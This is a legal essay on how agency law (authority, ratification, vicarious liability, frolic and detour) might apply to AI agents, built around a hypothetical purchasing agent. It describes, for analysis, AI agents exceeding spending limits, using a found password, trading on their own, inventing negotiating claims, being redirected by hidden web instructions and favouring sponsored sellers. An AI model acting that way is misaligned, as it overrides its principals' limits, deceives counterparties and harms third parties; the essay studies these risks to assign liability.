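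The clerk's own assurances can't create this power, because the supplier's belief must come from something the company communicated. An AI agent's claim that it may sign for the company therefore adds little to the supplier's case. The supplier would need to point to something the company did, such as connecting the AI agent to a corporate purchasing account or honouring similar contracts last year. It is less clear how much a company communicates just by putting an AI agent into service. The supplier's argument gets stronger the more the company allows its AI agent to agree to.

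Under a related rule in section 2.05, *estoppel*, a company that made no such manifestation may still be liable for losses that the supplier suffers by relying on the deal. This applies if the company carelessly caused the supplier's belief, or knew of the belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it. It could cover a company that read in its AI agent's activity log that the supplier was preparing the first year's deliveries, and did nothing.

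The company can also *ratify* the contract. Ratification is a principal's later approval of an unauthorised act, and it generally has the same effect as authority given in advance. The company can ratify expressly or through conduct, such as accepting deliveries and paying the invoices. It must know the material facts. It must also ratify the whole transaction or none of it, so it couldn't keep the low first-year price and refuse the next two years.

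Ratification depends on what the principal knows, which may be very little when an AI agent acts quickly and often. A manager who clicks "approve" on a weekly summary of 400 purchases may not know that one of them is a three-year contract. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission, warns that AI providers could require users to approve the agent's acts after the fact and then present any harm as the user's own decision. The user can answer that they did not know enough to ratify the contract, at least where the summary left out its length.

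### Handing part of the job to someone else

The Restatement defines a *subagent* as a person whom a legal agent appoints to do part of the job, and for whose conduct the agent is responsible to the principal. Under section 3.15, the agent needs actual or apparent authority to make the appointment. Kolt describes two situations in which the agent usually has this authority. In one, the agent reasonably believes, based on something the principal communicated, that the principal consents. In the other, an emergency or another unforeseen event calls for action to protect the principal, and the agent and principal can't communicate.

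In the chair order, the clerk couldn't assume the company would accept an outside buyer with access to its payment card. The clerk could probably ask a colleague to compare prices. The colleague would be working for the company and would not be the clerk's subagent.

AI agents can start other AI agents and recruit people. Kolt mentions OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, in which researchers used the model to get a human worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep bots out. He asks whether a human subagent should report to the AI agent that appointed them or to the original human principal, who may know far less about what is happening.

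Section 3.15 doesn't directly cover this, because it requires a person at each link. If the purchasing agent starts a copy of itself to compare prices, the company is just running more software. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that an AI agent can't be the subagent of the company that provides it, because it couldn't be personally liable to the user or put the user's interests above the provider's. The provider would then be the legal agent, fully responsible for whatever the software did. That could suit a business that promises to represent its customers, like the paper's imaginary literary agency, which pitches new authors' books through AI agents. It is less convincing for a developer that only sells a tool and never agreed to act on anyone's behalf.

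### A rule that the Third Restatement dropped

The Restatement's previous edition, published in 1958, had one more way to hold a principal to an unauthorised act, called *inherent agency power*. It covered cases in which the principal was liable to a third party although the legal agent had neither actual nor apparent authority. The liability arose from the agency relationship itself and was meant to protect outsiders. DeMott's *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine* begins the history with a catch-all category called the "third bottle", for cases that fitted neither of the other two.

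DeMott led the drafting of the Third Restatement, so she had an interest in defending the decision to drop the doctrine. She argues that the drafters of the earlier edition saw a need for it partly because they defined apparent authority too narrowly. She also argues that the doctrine was so general that it threatened established limits on a principal's liability. It could even make a principal liable on a deal when the third party had notice that the legal agent lacked authority. In the chair order, the doctrine could have let a supplier enforce the supply contract despite having seen the $20,000 limit.

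The current edition deals with some of the hard cases through narrower rules. Suppose the clerk orders in the clerk's own name and never mentions the company. The supplier can't have relied on the company's manifestations, because it didn't know the company existed. Section 2.06 still prevents the company from relying on private instructions that gave the clerk less authority than a supplier who knew about the company would have expected. If courts extended this rule to software, it could matter for AI agents that deal with suppliers without revealing whom they serve.

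Inherent agency power might look attractive again, since it would protect people who deal with AI agents without asking what the software believed. DeMott's objection still applies, however. A rule that makes the company liable because it used an AI agent, whatever the supplier knew, gives the supplier no reason to check an unusual order. The current rules also manage in most cases without looking into the delegate's mind:

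| Rule | Whose state of mind matters | Does the delegate's belief matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The legal agent's | Yes, and it must be reasonable |
| Apparent authority | The third party's | No |
| Estoppel | The third party's, and sometimes the principal's | No |
| Ratification | The principal's | No |
| Appointment of a subagent | The appointing agent's, or the third party's if the authority is apparent | Sometimes |
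| Inherent agency power (before 2006) | Nobody's in particular | No |

### Whether software can have authority at all

The Restatement's comment to section 1.04 treats software as an instrument of its user "at present", and Kolt takes those two words to suggest that better technology could change the rule. He also notes that the comment cites only one supporting article, from 2000, and none of the earlier scholarship that disagreed. That article described an AI agent as a machine that simply responds to its programming and inputs, and Kolt considers such descriptions out of date.

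However, the requirement that a legal agent be a person doesn't depend on technology. An AI model doesn't gain the legal capacity to hold rights and owe obligations by becoming more capable; a legislature or court would have to grant it. So the comment seems right about current law, even if its description of software is outdated.

If the law treats an AI agent as only an instrument, the company using it can lose a defence. When a clerk signs the supply contract, the company can argue that the clerk exceeded their authority, but it would be odd to say this of a fax machine. The company may therefore be bound by the AI agent's contract where a clerk's signature would not have bound it. Statutes on electronic contracts deal with this question separately.

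Courts could still borrow the test for actual authority to interpret the company's order. The main obstacle is that the test requires the delegate to believe it has permission. Kolt calls it challenging and controversial to determine what an AI agent believes, and he mentions a proposal by the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin to rely on ascribed intentions and objective standards instead. For most of the chair order, this change would matter very little, because a court doesn't need to know what the software believed to ask whether a reasonable person with the same information would have bought the membership.

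The missing belief matters more when the delegate apparently recognises a limit and ignores it. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues describe an AI agent that received a request about files from someone other than its owner. It recognised that it should consult the owner, but complied without doing so. A human who did this would lack actual authority because they didn't believe the owner had agreed. A court could treat the AI agent's recorded reasoning as evidence that it should have asked the owner, without deciding whether the software believed anything.

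### Implied authority and value alignment

Lawyers call authority to take necessary or incidental steps *implied authority*. Riedl, a computer scientist, and Desai, a law professor, compare it to *value alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values when their instructions are incomplete. They argue that both fields face the same difficulty, because neither a principal nor a programmer writing an objective for software can list every acceptable step in advance. In law, whether an unlisted step is authorized depends on what the legal agent reasonably understood. Developers try to fill the gap through training. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer uses those predictions to adjust the first model.

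Riedl and Desai argue that this training makes models better at inferring the unstated parts of a request. They consider it increasingly unlikely that an AI agent with a harmless assignment would choose a plan that overtly harms anyone. Experiments and incident records are better evidence for this prediction than a resemblance between two fields is. Riedl and Desai accept that smaller mistakes will remain. An AI agent that buys groceries might have implied authority to get eggs at the best price, but the software can't easily predict what its user would want when bird flu has made all eggs expensive.

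The comparison is useful, but actual authority depends on what a particular principal communicated, while alignment training mostly teaches a model what people in general find helpful, honest and harmless. Most people might welcome a furniture membership, but this company has a policy against subscriptions. If the AI agent has been given that policy, section 2.02 gives more weight to the policy than to the average customer's preferences.

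Desai and Riedl identify a more serious gap in loyalty. In their example, a user asks for a phonograph for less than $450, and the AI agent buys one for $350 although another seller has the same model for $300, perhaps because its developer earns a commission from the first seller. The purchase is helpful and within the limit, but a human legal agent who chose the more expensive seller for a commission would breach the duty of loyalty. They therefore want developers to add loyalty to the aims of alignment training, along with disclosure to third parties that an AI agent is acting for someone.

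Similarly, a clerk who bought the $300 membership to collect a referral fee would be in breach of duty, even though the company saved money. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 AI models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, and they treat such favouritism as a breach of the user's trust. Reading the user's order more carefully won't reveal whether a developer's interests influenced which subgoals an AI agent picked.

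### What the analogy leaves out

Kolt also finds that agency law identifies the right problems, including hidden information, unclear authority and divided loyalty, but he doubts that its remedies suit AI agents. Principals normally motivate legal agents with pay or the threat of penalties, but an AI agent has no bank account to protect. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that programming software to care about its own resources would create the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Often the problem is a lack of competence rather than motivation. A bonus wouldn't help an AI agent that misreads a supplier's returns policy.

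Monitoring is difficult because AI agents can act faster than people can follow, and sometimes in unexpected ways. Kolt cites legal scholars who see a basic problem in asking humans to supervise systems designed to outperform them. Enforcement is also difficult, since it is unclear how anyone could fine or shame a program. Kolt proposes instead that the law divide liability among the people who design, operate and use AI agents, and that these people make the agents' activity easier to see.

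Desai and Riedl reply that online commerce already has controls that don't depend on the delegate's fear of punishment. In one of their examples, a historian asks an AI agent to find a rare book and forgets to set a maximum price. The AI agent tries to buy a copy for $24 million, and the credit card company declines the payment. Banks also send alerts and can reverse many purchases. These controls would protect the historian, but not necessarily the company that ordered chairs. An AI agent can accept a three-year contract with a click that moves no money, so the bank would have nothing to decline until the invoices arrived.

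Cheong and colleagues go further and argue that the principal-agent relationship itself doesn't fit AI agents. Agency law assumes that one principal controls one legal agent, even when many such pairs form a chain. But the people who train a model, host it, build a product around it and use it all shape what an AI agent does, and the user can see only part of their influence. The software can't agree to act for anyone, as Desai and Riedl also observe, and *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that programming it to act dutifully does not create a legal duty. Cheong and colleagues doubt that it could meet such a duty, because current models sometimes miss their users' constraints, can't reliably tell who is giving an order, and explain their own reasoning inaccurately. For similar reasons, Cheong and colleagues reject the analogy between AI providers and employers who are liable for their employees'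 wrongs.

Developers may fix some of those failures, so evidence about today's models is a weak basis for a permanent rule. The argument about control should last longer. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a traveller who asks an airline's AI agent to book a flight for less than $300. The software serves the traveller's wishes in a sense, but the traveller is at best a third party dealing with the airline. A court must therefore identify the principal before asking what the principal authorised, and the principal may not be the person who typed the request.

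These objections apply more strongly to some parts of agency law than to others. The duties in sections 8.01 to 8.12 require someone who can owe them, and software can't. The test in section 2.02 mainly requires an order, a context and a standard of reasonableness, and the chair order has all three. A court can decide that the membership was incidental to the company's objective and the supply contract was not, even if nobody involved was a legal agent. It would then need another body of law to decide who pays.

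### Limits that a machine can check

If an AI agent can't be trusted to interpret its authority, the principal could write that authority down in a form that other software enforces. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. An AI agent would carry a digital credential that identifies the user and records what the user has allowed. The paper also proposes a way to translate permissions from ordinary language into settings that a computer can apply and a person can inspect later.

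For the chair order, the credential might allow purchases of office furniture up to $20,000 until Friday. The supplier's system could check it before accepting the order and refuse the $60,000 contract. A supplier that could read the limit would struggle to claim it reasonably believed the AI agent had authority to exceed it, which would make the argument for apparent authority much weaker. Desai and Riedl see this as an advantage over human delegates, who may misdescribe their authority to the people they deal with.

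Limits are harder to write for subgoals nobody has thought of. A credential that allows only furniture would block the $300 membership, which section 2.02 would probably permit. The company could also allow "related purchases", but then somebody has to decide what is related, which the machine-checkable rule was meant to avoid. A human driver can buy fuel even if no list mentions it, because the legal test is what is reasonable at the time, and software that checks only a list can't apply that test.

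The company can still limit a subgoal's effects without predicting it. It could cap the total the AI agent may commit, including future payments, and forbid contracts longer than a month. These rules would stop the three-year supply contract and any membership that committed the company to renewals, but allow a one-off membership. The rules depend on the supplier's system to report the full commitment accurately, since a checker given only the first payment could let the supply contract through.

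The AI agent could ask the user about any step that is neither permitted nor forbidden. Desai and Riedl suggest that it explain what it intends to do and why before taking a step the user can't reverse. Too many explanations would defeat the purpose of delegating, and Desai and Riedl want more research on when an AI agent should ask. Under the Restatement, a human agent has to make much the same judgement but, unlike an AI agent, may be liable for wrongly deciding not to ask.

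## When a delegate's act stops being the principal's responsibility: frolic and detour

Unlike the supplier in the chair order, the rival whose prices leaked has no contract to argue about, so it has to sue in *tort*, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, defamation and the misuse of secrets. A human clerk who commits a tort is personally liable. Under *vicarious liability*, also called respondeat superior, the clerk's employer is liable too, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This liability covers only acts within the *scope of employment*, which courts usually judge by what the employee was trying to do.

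### Cases about employees who went astray

In *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English case that LawTeacher (2019) summarises, the defendant's servant carelessly drove a horse and cart into a man walking on a public road and broke his leg. The servant had left the route of his errand. The judge, Baron Parke, told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had gone out of his way while on the master's business, but not if he was "going on a frolic of his own". The jury found for the injured man. Lawyers now call the first kind of departure a *detour* and the second a *frolic*.

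A later English case is an example of a frolic. A driver had finished the day's deliveries and collected the key to the stable. Instead of putting the horse away, he took the cart out again for his own purposes, without his masters' knowledge, and caused an accident. His masters were not liable, because he had started a new journey unrelated to their business.

In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to stop a rival company's bus from getting ahead, and the rival bus overturned. His employer had given its drivers printed instructions not to race or obstruct other buses. The court still held the employer liable because the driver was doing his job, driving the bus and winning passengers, even though he did it in a forbidden way. Mr Justice Willes reasoned that a master could otherwise escape liability just by giving his servants secret instructions.

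The American case *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968) is harder to explain by what the employee wanted. A Coast Guard ship was in a floating dry dock in Brooklyn. A sailor named Lane came back drunk from shore leave and turned some wheels on the dock wall, which let water into the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its supports and hit the wall, and part of the dock sank. Judge Henry Friendly accepted that Lane had not been trying to serve the government. He still held the government liable, because sailors who have to cross a dock to reach their beds may well damage it, and a business should answer for accidents characteristic of its activities. He added that the government would not have been liable if Lane had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, because a sailor posed no risk there that other customers did not.

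The UK Supreme Court again considered the employee's purpose in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). Andrew Skelton, a senior auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, resented being disciplined for using the company's mail room to send out things he sold on eBay (Haynes Boone, *Revenge of the Seething Auditor*, 2020). His job later gave him access to the payroll data of about 100,000 employees, which he had to pass to the company's outside auditors. He kept a copy and put it on a file-sharing website. According to the New Law Journal (2020), he also sent it to newspapers, posing as a member of the public who had found it online, and more than 5,500 employees sued Morrisons.

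Two lower courts held Morrisons liable, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. As the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2020) reports, publishing the data was not part of Skelton's "field of activities", the functions that Morrisons had entrusted to him. The fact that his job gave him the opportunity to publish it was not enough to make Morrisons liable. The court also treated his reasons as highly relevant, since he was pursuing a personal vendetta and was not trying, even misguidedly, to further his employer's business.

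The bus driver and Skelton both did things their employers would have forbidden. The driver's employer had to pay because he was trying to win passengers for it, while Skelton's employer did not because he was trying to hurt it. Lane's case would have come out differently under the same test.

### Section 7.07 and the chair order

Section 7.07(2) of the American Law Institute's Restatement uses a test of purpose. An employee acts within the scope of employment when doing assigned work or "engaging in a course of conduct subject to the employer's control". An act is outside that scope if it belongs to a separate course of conduct that the employee did not mean "to serve any purpose of the employer".

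The word "any" matters because people often act for several reasons. A bus driver who blocks a rival partly out of spite and partly to win passengers still intends to serve one of his employer's purposes. An employee doesn't have to serve that purpose well, as in *Limpus*, where the accident did the bus company no good.

An instrumental subgoal tends to stay within the scope of employment, even if the employer prohibited it, because the employee pursues it to do the job. A goal that replaces the employer's tends to fall outside that scope. By contrast, a delegate who knowingly breaks a limit loses actual authority.

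Suppose a human clerk takes the fourth step in the chair order and uses a found password to read the rival's prices. The clerk has no actual authority to do this, and no reasonable clerk would think otherwise. But the clerk wants the prices to buy the company's chairs more cheaply, so the company would probably be liable to the rival under section 7.07. An English court would ask how closely the act was connected with the clerk's field of activities. Comparing prices is an ordinary part of a purchasing clerk's job, but breaking into an account isn't, so the company could more easily contest liability there.

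The rival had even less say than the company in how the company buys furniture, which is a reason to make the company pay even for something it would have forbidden. Dalley (2011), in *A Theory of Agency Law*, argues more generally that a principal who chooses to work through someone else gets the benefits of that choice and should therefore bear its foreseeable costs, including those of unauthorised acts.

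For the fifth step, suppose the clerk buys and resells chairs for personal profit, describes a broken chair as sound, and the buyer is hurt when it collapses. This is a frolic. The clerk's use of the company's computer and supplier accounts doesn't make the company liable, just as Skelton's access to the payroll didn't make Morrisons liable.

The answer could change if the clerk meant the profits for the company. The trading would still be a substituted goal, because nobody asked for it and it did nothing for the chair order. But making money is a purpose of most companies, and the test in section 7.07 is whether the employee meant to serve *any* purpose of the employer. So a substituted goal is not always a frolic. In people it usually is, because they tend to abandon their work for reasons of their own. An AI agent has no account of its own to put the profits in. If it trades through the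 company's account, the money goes to the company, whether or not anyone wanted it to trade.

### Treating the user as an employer

If an AI agent is legally just an instrument, none of these rules applies to it directly. The company would normally be liable to the rival only if it had been careless itself, for example by giving the AI agent access to a file of other people's passwords. Under the employer analogy, a careful company would be liable too.

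*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) argues that an AI system is like an employee who is *judgment-proof*, meaning too poor to pay what a court orders. The victim gets nothing unless someone else pays, and Lior thinks that should be whoever controls the system. That person can take precautions and buy insurance, while the victim usually can't prevent the harm.

Lior also explains why carelessness is too narrow a test. A court applying a negligence rule considers whether someone took enough care on a particular occasion, and mostly ignores how often they did the risky thing. Under strict liability, a company that sends an AI agent on 10,000 errands pays for the harm from all of them, however careful it was, so it has a reason to ask whether it needs so many.

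Lior identifies the principal by looking at who could supervise and control the system. Her example is a security robot that runs over a small child in a shopping centre's car park. If the centre owns the robot and chose its route, the centre is probably the principal. If the designer knew about the fault and had not updated the software, the designer should share the liability. Lior lists owners, operators, designers, trainers and programmers as possible principals. Where several qualify, the victim could collect the whole loss from any of them.

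However, Lior also claims that an AI system can never leave the scope of employment. She describes AI systems as "mono-purpose" and excessively loyal, controlled by their principals and without true autonomy. In her view, they cannot go on a frolic because they have no purposes of their own. If she is right, the company would be liable for the chair trading as well as the password.

The description suits a patrol robot better than a general AI agent that can do tasks as different as writing software and buying furniture. But an experiment in *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) gives the description some support. Gervais and Nay told an AI agent to build a working web server with a login system, then deliberately caused a series of failures, such as missing software, blocked files and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent often changed its methods, sometimes switching programming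 languages, but it never replaced the objective with a different one. When it gave up, it acknowledged the obstacles.

Fifty trials without a substituted goal are still compatible with a true substitution rate of almost 6%, which would be high for a company that places thousands of orders. The task also contained only technical obstacles and offered the AI agent no rival aim, such as an easy profit. The experiment is better evidence that AI agents persist with an assigned goal than that they can't abandon one.

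A better argument for Lior's conclusion doesn't depend on how loyal the software is. When a clerk goes on a frolic, the law releases the employer, but the injured party can still sue the clerk, who chose to do wrong. When an AI agent departs from its task, there is no such person, so releasing the company would leave the injured buyer with only the developer to sue, and the buyer may have no good claim there.

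### Four questions for an AI agent's log

Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that AI agents can go on frolics and that courts can tell when they do. The theory draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that when people act together, their plans fit together. Each person intends to reach the goal partly through what the other does, and each responds to the other. Yao claims only that AI agents behave enough like partners for users to trust them as partners, not that they share plans in Bratman's sense. Harm tends to occur when the user believes there is a shared plan but the AI agent is doing something else.

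Yao distinguishes four ways people and AI systems work together. A person may control the system step by step, as with a calculator, in which case the ordinary law on defective products applies. A person may set a goal and let the AI agent choose the means. The AI system may give advice that a person acts on, as when a lawyer relies on an AI model's legal research. In the fourth category, *autonomous drift*, an AI agent changes its aims without checking with the user.

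To classify a harmful step, a court would put four questions to the AI agent's log, the timed record of its instructions, plans and tool calls. Here is how they might apply to the chair order:

| Question | Using the found password | Trading chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person set an overall objective? | Yes, 200 chairs by Friday | Yes, the same one |
| Do stated subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the harmful step, as means to an end? | Yes, the prices help it find cheaper chairs | No, the profits pay for nothing in the order |
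| Was the step within the AI agent's stated capabilities and permissions? | No, nobody gave it the password | Doubtful, since it may buy chairs but nobody let it sell them |
| Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, such as affecting a third party? | Yes | Yes |
| Yao's category | Authorised goal, self-chosen means | Autonomous drift |

The classification depends mostly on the second question. A harmful or forbidden step is not a substituted goal as long as it leads towards the user's objective, which matches *Limpus*. On this basis, Yao classes an AI agent's unauthorised promise to pay for a sponsorship as a means, and a companion chatbot's drift into encouraging self-harm as a frolic. The fourth question determines whether the AI agent should have asked first, and doesn't affect how the step is classified.

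Courts would classify each step separately. If the purchasing agent looked for a discount, traded chairs for two days and then placed the order, only the trading would be a frolic. The older cases also treat a driver who returns from a frolic as back on the employer's business.

The second question may be too easy to satisfy, because money and information help with almost any goal. An AI agent that writes "earn funds for the chair order" before each trade supplies the missing connection, even if it already has enough money. Yao asks for a connection "in ordinary means-end terms", so a court could reject one that made no practical sense. But the court would then have to read the log and also judge whether the step was plausible.

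Another difficulty is that the developer or deployer often controls the log and may also be the defendant. Yao would let courts treat missing or selective records as evidence of a defective design and, if necessary, make the party that kept the log prove its case. That gives companies a good reason to keep complete logs, but if a log kept in good faith is unclear, it doesn't help a court find out what happened.

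### Who pays after a frolic

When an AI agent goes on a frolic, Yao would release the user from all responsibility and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. The defect is that the system could abandon the shared plan without having to check with anyone.

The rule on frolics explains why an employer doesn't pay, but it has never made the employee's school or previous employer pay instead. So the developer's liability has to come from product law. Under the American test that Gervais and Nay quote, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced its foreseeable risks. Someone who sues the developer would therefore have to show what the developer should have done differently.

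American product liability also mainly covers injuries and damage to property. The buyer hurt by the collapsing chair might have a claim, but a business that only lost money because of the AI agent's trades might not. A rule that moves liability from the user to the developer could in practice leave no one liable for that business's loss.

In the better design Yao describes, the AI agent would explain any high-risk act and get the user's approval before taking it. It would also show how certain it is of its advice, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A user could turn off some approvals, which might make the user partly responsible for what followed. But permission to "send replies autonomously" would not excuse a design that let the AI agent publish false accusations. Yao admits that nobody has tested whether these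 measures work, and that users may come to click "approve" out of habit.

### Employee or independent contractor

Yao applies the law on *independent contractors* to cases where an AI agent pursues an authorised goal by means it chose itself. Someone who hires a plumber to fix a leak is generally not liable if the plumber carelessly floods the flat below, because the plumber runs a separate business and decides how to do the work. In Yao's view, a user who asks an AI agent for a result is in a similar position. Liability for harmful means should therefore normally fall on the developer or deployer that failed to limit what the agent could do, though the user would still be responsible for means they controlled or knowingly approved.

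This would free users too easily. Under section 7.07(3) of the Restatement, a legal agent is an employee if the principal controls, or "has the right to control", how the agent works. The right is enough, even if the principal never uses it. The company in the chair order specified only a result, but a human clerk given the same order would still be an employee, because the company could tell the clerk at any time to avoid certain websites. If it can do the same with its AI agent, it looks more like an employer than like the plumber's customer.

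Yao's scheme as a whole also has odd consequences. Users who delegate only a goal are generally not liable for the AI agent's means, and they are not liable at all when the agent drifts. If they control every step, the agent counts as a tool. No category makes a user liable in the way an employer is, even though a company may use an AI agent to do exactly what an employee used to do. A company could also reduce its liability by giving vaguer instructions and supervising less.

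Gervais and Nay reach nearly the opposite result. They argue that a principal who delegates more discretion takes on more risk, and that a broad instruction to an AI agent creates a broad scope of employment, covering "all actions in service of that mandate". A company that orders an AI agent to "get the best terms available" would then be liable for more of the agent's actions than a company that names the supplier and the price. This view fits better with Dalley's principle, because the company that delegates more also benefits more. It also fits the Restatement, under which discretion alone doesn't turn an employee into a contractor.

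In Gervais and Nay's second experiment, pairs of AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times, with broad goals and no script. They always reached an agreement, and they often misled each other without being told to, for instance by inventing a budget limit. If a purchasing agent invented a competing offer to get cheaper chairs, the lie would be an instrumental subgoal. The company might not be responsible for it under Yao's approach, but would be under Gervais and Nay's.

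Yao's approach is more convincing when the user is an ordinary consumer, who may be unable to inspect an AI agent's plans, restrict its tools or change its training through an app. The developer can do all of this, and can correct a fault for every user at once. The user and the developer may therefore share the right to control that section 7.07 requires. But a business that installs its own purchasing agent, sets its permissions and gives it orders is both deployer and user and has most of that right, so even Yao's rule might make it liable.

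People who hire contractors may still be liable for choosing an incompetent one, for some especially dangerous work, and for duties that the law doesn't allow them to pass on. Even if courts treated AI agents like contractors, a company that chose an agent known to misuse passwords might be liable.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) warn in *Operational Agency* that an AI agent's autonomy can protect everyone involved from liability. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and it starts several other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Under copyright law, vicarious liability depends partly on the right and ability to supervise the copying, and the user may have had neither. The developer can reply that it made a general-purpose tool. California has limited such arguments by barring defendants from relying on an AI system's autonomy as a defence, but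 they can still dispute causation and foreseeability, as Lee, Ryan and colleagues note in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (2026).

### Whether software can intend to serve anyone

The main objection to applying section 7.07 to software is that its test depends on what the employee intended. If an AI agent intends nothing, both sides can use the test. The company can argue that the AI agent never intended to serve it, so any independent course of conduct is outside the scope of employment. The injured person can argue, as Lior does, that the AI agent never had a purpose of its own and so could never leave the company's service.

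Vicarious liability also requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and software that owes nobody a legal duty can't do so. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) sets out a framework in which AI agents themselves bear legal duties. Other scholars think the law can manage without imposing duties on AI agents.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, accept that today's AI systems lack human intentions, but point out that the law already has two ways to deal with minds it can't examine. It can ascribe an intention, as when it treats people as having intended what they knew was substantially certain to follow from their acts. Or it can apply an objective standard, as in negligence, where a defendant has to behave like a reasonable person whatever they were thinking.

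Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and require reasonable care from those who design, maintain and use it. They argue that the law sometimes looks at what a person actually thought in order to protect human freedom. For example, people might be afraid to criticise politicians if an honest mistake could make them liable. Software has no such freedom to protect, so there is less reason to require proof of its state of mind.

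Presuming that an AI agent intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts works well for deciding whether its conduct was wrongful. A court can treat the use of a stranger's password as a deliberate intrusion without deciding whether the software had a mental state. The presumption works less well for deciding whether the conduct was a frolic. If the agent trades chairs, a court can presume it intended the chairs to change hands, but can't tell from that whether the trading was meant to serve the company.

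Their most useful principle for that purpose is that people should not get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". If the company would be liable for a clerk who used the password, it should be liable for an AI agent that did so. But the comparison gives a less satisfying result for the chair trading. An employer would not be liable for a clerk's frolic, so the company would not be liable either, and the injured buyer would have no clerk to sue. Holding the company to the same standard can therefore leave the victim worse off than if a clerk had done the trading.

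Gervais and Nay reply to the objection by reading intent *functionally*. Courts have never been able to observe intentions directly. They infer them from behaviour, and they attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds. On this view, a court can treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether it is conscious. Gervais and Nay suggest five factors:

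- how far the AI agent acted on its own initiative
- whether it persisted towards a goal despite obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting was

Only the first two factors help much in identifying a frolic. An AI agent's behaviour after an obstacle can be good evidence of what it was pursuing. If the purchasing agent keeps trading after the company's chairs arrive, it probably wasn't trading to pay for them. The other three are reasons to hold somebody responsible, but a system can be very hard to explain and still have been working on its assigned task.

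Other proposals also rely on observable behaviour. Mukherjee and Chang would substitute a system's goal-directedness for intent and its predictions for foresight, and would treat its safety features as evidence of care. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) defines intentionality as a pattern of behaviour that includes purpose, foresight and commitment over time, and argues that it depends on how developers design the system. If this is right, a developer that builds an AI agent to pursue goals for weeks has partly decided how far the agent will act like someone with intentions.

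The functional reading answers most of the objection. A court can identify an AI agent's goal about as well as a person's, and sometimes better, because there may be a log. But under section 7.07, a court must also determine whose purpose the employee meant to serve, and knowing the goal doesn't by itself establish whom it was meant to benefit.

### Aims that came from training

A court usually has to decide whether a human employee was serving the employer's purposes or their own, but an AI agent's aims can also come from its developer. Suppose the developer has trained the purchasing agent to favour sellers that pay the developer a commission, and one of these sellers breaks a neighbour's fence while delivering chairs. The purchase served the developer, but it also got the company its chairs. Any purpose of the employer satisfies section 7.07, so the developer's hidden aim would not by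 itself take the purchase outside the scope of employment. The company might have a claim against the developer, but the neighbour would not have to wait for that claim to be resolved before seeking compensation from the company.

The Restatement allows a legal agent to act for several principals at once, and section 3.16 lets two or more principals appoint one together. That doesn't describe the usual relationship between a developer and a user very well, since the developer has no interest in whether the company gets chairs. Lior's broader approach, in which anyone with enough control can be a principal, would cover both. The neighbour could then sue either one, and the two companies would be left to divide the cost.

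An AI agent's aim may serve an outsider, as when a hidden instruction on a web page makes the agent send the company's money to a thief. Lior treats a hacker who takes over an AI system as its temporary principal. Because hackers are hard to find, she would look next to the designer, programmer or manufacturer before the owner, who can do little to prevent hacking. This reasoning is less persuasive if the owner chose to let the AI agent read unknown websites and make payments without approval.

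The hardest cases involve aims that nobody wanted. Suppose the developer trained the AI agent by rewarding it for making money in simulated businesses, and it now trades chairs whenever it has access to a payment card. Neither the developer nor the company wanted it to trade in this company's office. A test based on purpose would release both, because the trading wasn't meant to serve either of them. The buyer with the broken chair would then have to prove that one of them was careless or that the product was defective.

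*Bushey* avoids this problem because it doesn't require a purpose. Lane served nobody by turning the wheels, and the court asked instead whether damage of that kind was characteristic of the government's activity. A court could ask the same about the chair trading. If AI agents with access to money are known to make unwanted trades, that risk comes with using them. A company that gives one a payment card would then be in a similar position to the government when it gave its sailors access to the dock.

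The risk also comes with the business of making these systems. The same tendency may appear in every copy of a model, and the developer is the one that can train it away. Ayres and Balkin, writing about defamation by AI models, suggest that each company's duty should depend on its part in producing the system, since one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third offer it to the public. Gervais and Nay similarly make developers responsible for training and objectives, and deployers for safeguards and access. In the chair-trading example, this would make the developer responsible for the habit and the company responsible for access to the payment card.

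A drawback of this approach is that the characteristic risks of a new technology are hard to identify in advance, and a broad enough description of them would cover everything an AI agent does. Judge Friendly's example of the bar suggests a limit, because an employer is not liable where the employee creates no risk beyond those of ordinary life. An AI agent that resells chairs to strangers at high speed probably creates such a risk, but one that passes on a supplier's mistaken description, as any shop might, perhaps doesn't.

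## How electronic-agent statutes bind people to contracts their software made

The supplier in the chair order wants the company to perform a $60,000 contract that the company's AI agent accepted, so it doesn't have to prove a tort. American lawmakers adopted rules for such contracts around 2000, when the software mostly reordered stock. Under those rules, a contract can exist even if no person read it. It is much less clear whether the company can object that its software went too far.

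### Rules meant to replace paper

The main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model statutes for the states. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. Congress followed in June 2000 with the E-SIGN Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* (2010).

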